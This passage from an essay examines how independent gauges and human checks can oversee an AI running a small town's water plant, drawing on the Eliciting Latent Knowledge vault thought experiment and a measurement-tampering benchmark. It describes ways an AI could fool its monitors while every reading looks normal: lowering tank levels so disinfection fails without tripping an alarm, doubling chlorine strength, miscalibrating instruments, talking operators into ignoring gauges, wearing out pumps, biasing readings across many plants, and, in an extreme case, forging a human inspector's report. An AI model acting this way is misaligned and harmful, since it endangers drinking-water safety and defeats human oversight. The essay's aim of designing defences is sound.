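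The actual extra cost would be lower than $3 per resident, because the plant already has to do some of this work. Utilities serving up to 3,300 people can choose to routinely monitor chlorine with one to four hand samples a day, depending on their size. The equipment adds a one-time cost, probably mostly for the second analyzer. The estimate also assumes that the plant has an operator on site every day. If the town bought the AI to do without one, this arrangement cancels part of the saving.

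### The vault, the fake diamond and the unmeasured harm

An AI could keep every trusted reading normal while doing harm somewhere else. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit AI safety group Alignment Research Center, studies this problem with a thought experiment. An AI protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A prediction model uses the current view from a camera in the vault to predict what the camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system carries out a sequence whose video does.

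Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the video. Keeping thieves out produces a good video, but so does tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the lens. If people select actions by how the result looks, they will sometimes select actions that only make it look good, even if the AI has no wish to deceive.

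In the water plant, a tampered camera corresponds to a false value on the operator display, and a trusted gauge is a good defense against that. A fake diamond corresponds to a process that really does produce the right reading while the water is bad, which the gauge can't detect.

Chlorine provides a realistic example because it needs time to work. The federal rule multiplies the residual by the contact time in minutes. At 10°C, a pH of 7.5 and 1.0 mg/L, the product must be at least 134 to kill or disable 99.9% of *Giardia*, a parasite. The water must therefore stay in contact with the chlorine for 134 minutes. Real tanks need a safety margin, because some of the water takes a shortcut, but in an ideal one:

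| At peak flow (150 cubic meters an hour) | Normal level | Lowered level |
|---|---|---|
| Tank level | 4 m | 2.6 m |
| Contact time | 160 minutes | 104 minutes |
| Chlorine residual | 1.0 mg/L | 1.0 mg/L |
| Outlet pressure | 5 bar | 5 bar |
| Low-level alarm (2.5 m) | Silent | Silent |
| Enough disinfection? | Yes | No |

An AI that kept the tank low to save pumping energy could cause this without falsifying anything. An engineer who chose the alarm level only to keep the pumps from running dry would miss the problem, but it is easy to fix once someone notices it. Raising the float alarm to about 3.4 meters ensures enough contact time at peak flow, though the alarm will go off more often.

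Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to rely on them. They think a sufficiently capable AI might defeat any set of sensors, and they want methods that work even in the worst case. They also consider it dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. They would prefer to train the AI to report what it knows, including whether the camera shows what is really happening.

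That approach has an unsolved problem. People can train the AI's answers only on cases where they know the truth, and there an AI that reports what a person would believe gets the same score as one that reports what it knows. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, which is when the answer matters. In a later post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center was still looking for a way to distinguish a diamond that is really there from one that only appears to be.

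*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides a practical test made up of four text-based datasets. In each, several measurements all indicate success, and a detector has to decide whether the success was real or the AI had manipulated the measurements. The paper concludes that there is much room for improvement. Staff at a waterworks are in a better position than such a detector because they can often find out the truth by taking a sample.

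The vault thought experiment also deliberately sets harsher conditions than a waterworks would face. Astral Codex Ten points out that in real life people would first try simple precautions, such as a camera that nobody can hack, which the thought experiment sets aside. Independent gauges are such a precaution. They answer the objection well for any harm that someone has thought to measure, but it still holds for harms nobody has thought of, and adding gauges reduces that problem without removing it.

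It would be harder for the AI to produce misleadingly good readings, by accident or on purpose, on a gauge it doesn't know about. But the gauge is hard to keep secret if the AI handles purchase orders and maintenance records, or can see operators reacting to something it has no data on.

### The people who read and maintain the gauges

An AI that can't alter a gauge may still influence the people who use and maintain it. It might schedule the gauge for replacement, write the wrong range into a calibration order or tell the operator that the instrument has been unreliable lately. It could also order chlorine solution at twice the usual strength. If nobody checked the label, the feeder's maximum dose would rise from 3.75 to 7.5 mg/L without any change to the feeder.

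Practical measures can counter most of these routes. The hand test would reveal the stronger solution. A card on the wall can give the correct ranges, limits and solution strength, and only a named engineer should be able to change it. The technician who calibrates the independent instruments can work from that card, under a contract that the AI doesn't manage. Two neighboring towns could exchange operators for one round a month, so that someone who doesn't depend on the local AI also sees the gauges. Federal rules already require a state-approved person to measure the chlorine.

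These measures work less well when the AI persuades the operator to disregard the gauge. An operator who has followed the AI's advice successfully for two years has good reason to believe it when it says the gauge is wrong, and the AI will often be right. Requiring the operator to act on the gauge anyway helps, but operators tend to break such a rule if it seems pointless.

Christiano and colleagues consider a much worse case, in which a person who visits the vault is one more sensor. They worry that the AI, probably together with other AI systems, might incapacitate the visitor and forge the visitor's report. Nothing suggests that a water plant's AI could do this today, but a gauge would not help against one that could. The objection can therefore be answered for ordinary influence, but not for this extreme case.

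### Damage inside the limits and harm across many sites

Equipment can be damaged while every reading stays within its limits. Suppose the AI switches the outlet pumps on and off ten times an hour to save a little energy. The pressure stays near 5 bar, but the motors wear out in months, and the town may conclude that it bought poor pumps.

The reply is to measure accumulated stress as well as momentary values. A mechanical counter on the motor's contactor adds one at every start, and the operator can copy down the total on each round. A jump from the usual 40 starts a day to 240 will be obvious. Opening a pump once a year can also reveal wear that nobody predicted. This works fairly well for equipment because wear leaves physical traces, but someone has to look for them before the damage becomes serious.

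One AI product may also run many plants. Suppose it runs 200 of them and reports the chlorine residual as 5% higher than it is. In a single plant, the error is 0.05 mg/L, well within the acceptable difference of 0.15, so no operator would notice. Combining the hand tests would expose it. If honest differences vary by about 10% from plant to plant and are unrelated, their average over 200 plants varies by only:

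10% ÷ √200 ≈ 0.7%

A shift of 5% is about seven times that. Someone other than the AI's supplier would have to collect the hand-test results, and a bad batch of reagent sold to all 200 plants could produce the same pattern. Still, this is a good reply, and state regulators could probably carry it out with data that utilities already record.

It doesn't cover harm that appears only outside the plants. If all 200 plants started a 100-kilowatt pump in the same second, the power grid would suddenly have to supply an extra 20 megawatts. Every gauge in every plant would show a normal reading. Only the grid operator could measure the effect, and may not know that the plants share an AI. The objection therefore still applies to the plants' own instruments for this sort of harm.

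### Harms without a simple gauge

Other harms are physical but too complicated for a gauge to measure, such as bacterial contamination. For an unfiltered supply in a town of this size, the federal rule requires three samples of the source water a week, taken on separate days and analyzed by a certified laboratory. The laboratory is a good out-of-band check because the AI doesn't run it, but people may have drunk the water before the result arrives. Chlorine monitoring is useful partly because it gives a faster, indirect warning.

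Many harms aren't physical. An AI that runs a waterworks might leak customers' data, treat some neighborhoods unfairly when it decides whose supply to reduce, or give an intruder a route into the town's other computers, all while the pressure, tank level and chlorine stay normal. Measurement can't address these harms, so a town that worries about them has to limit what the AI can access and have people audit its decisions.
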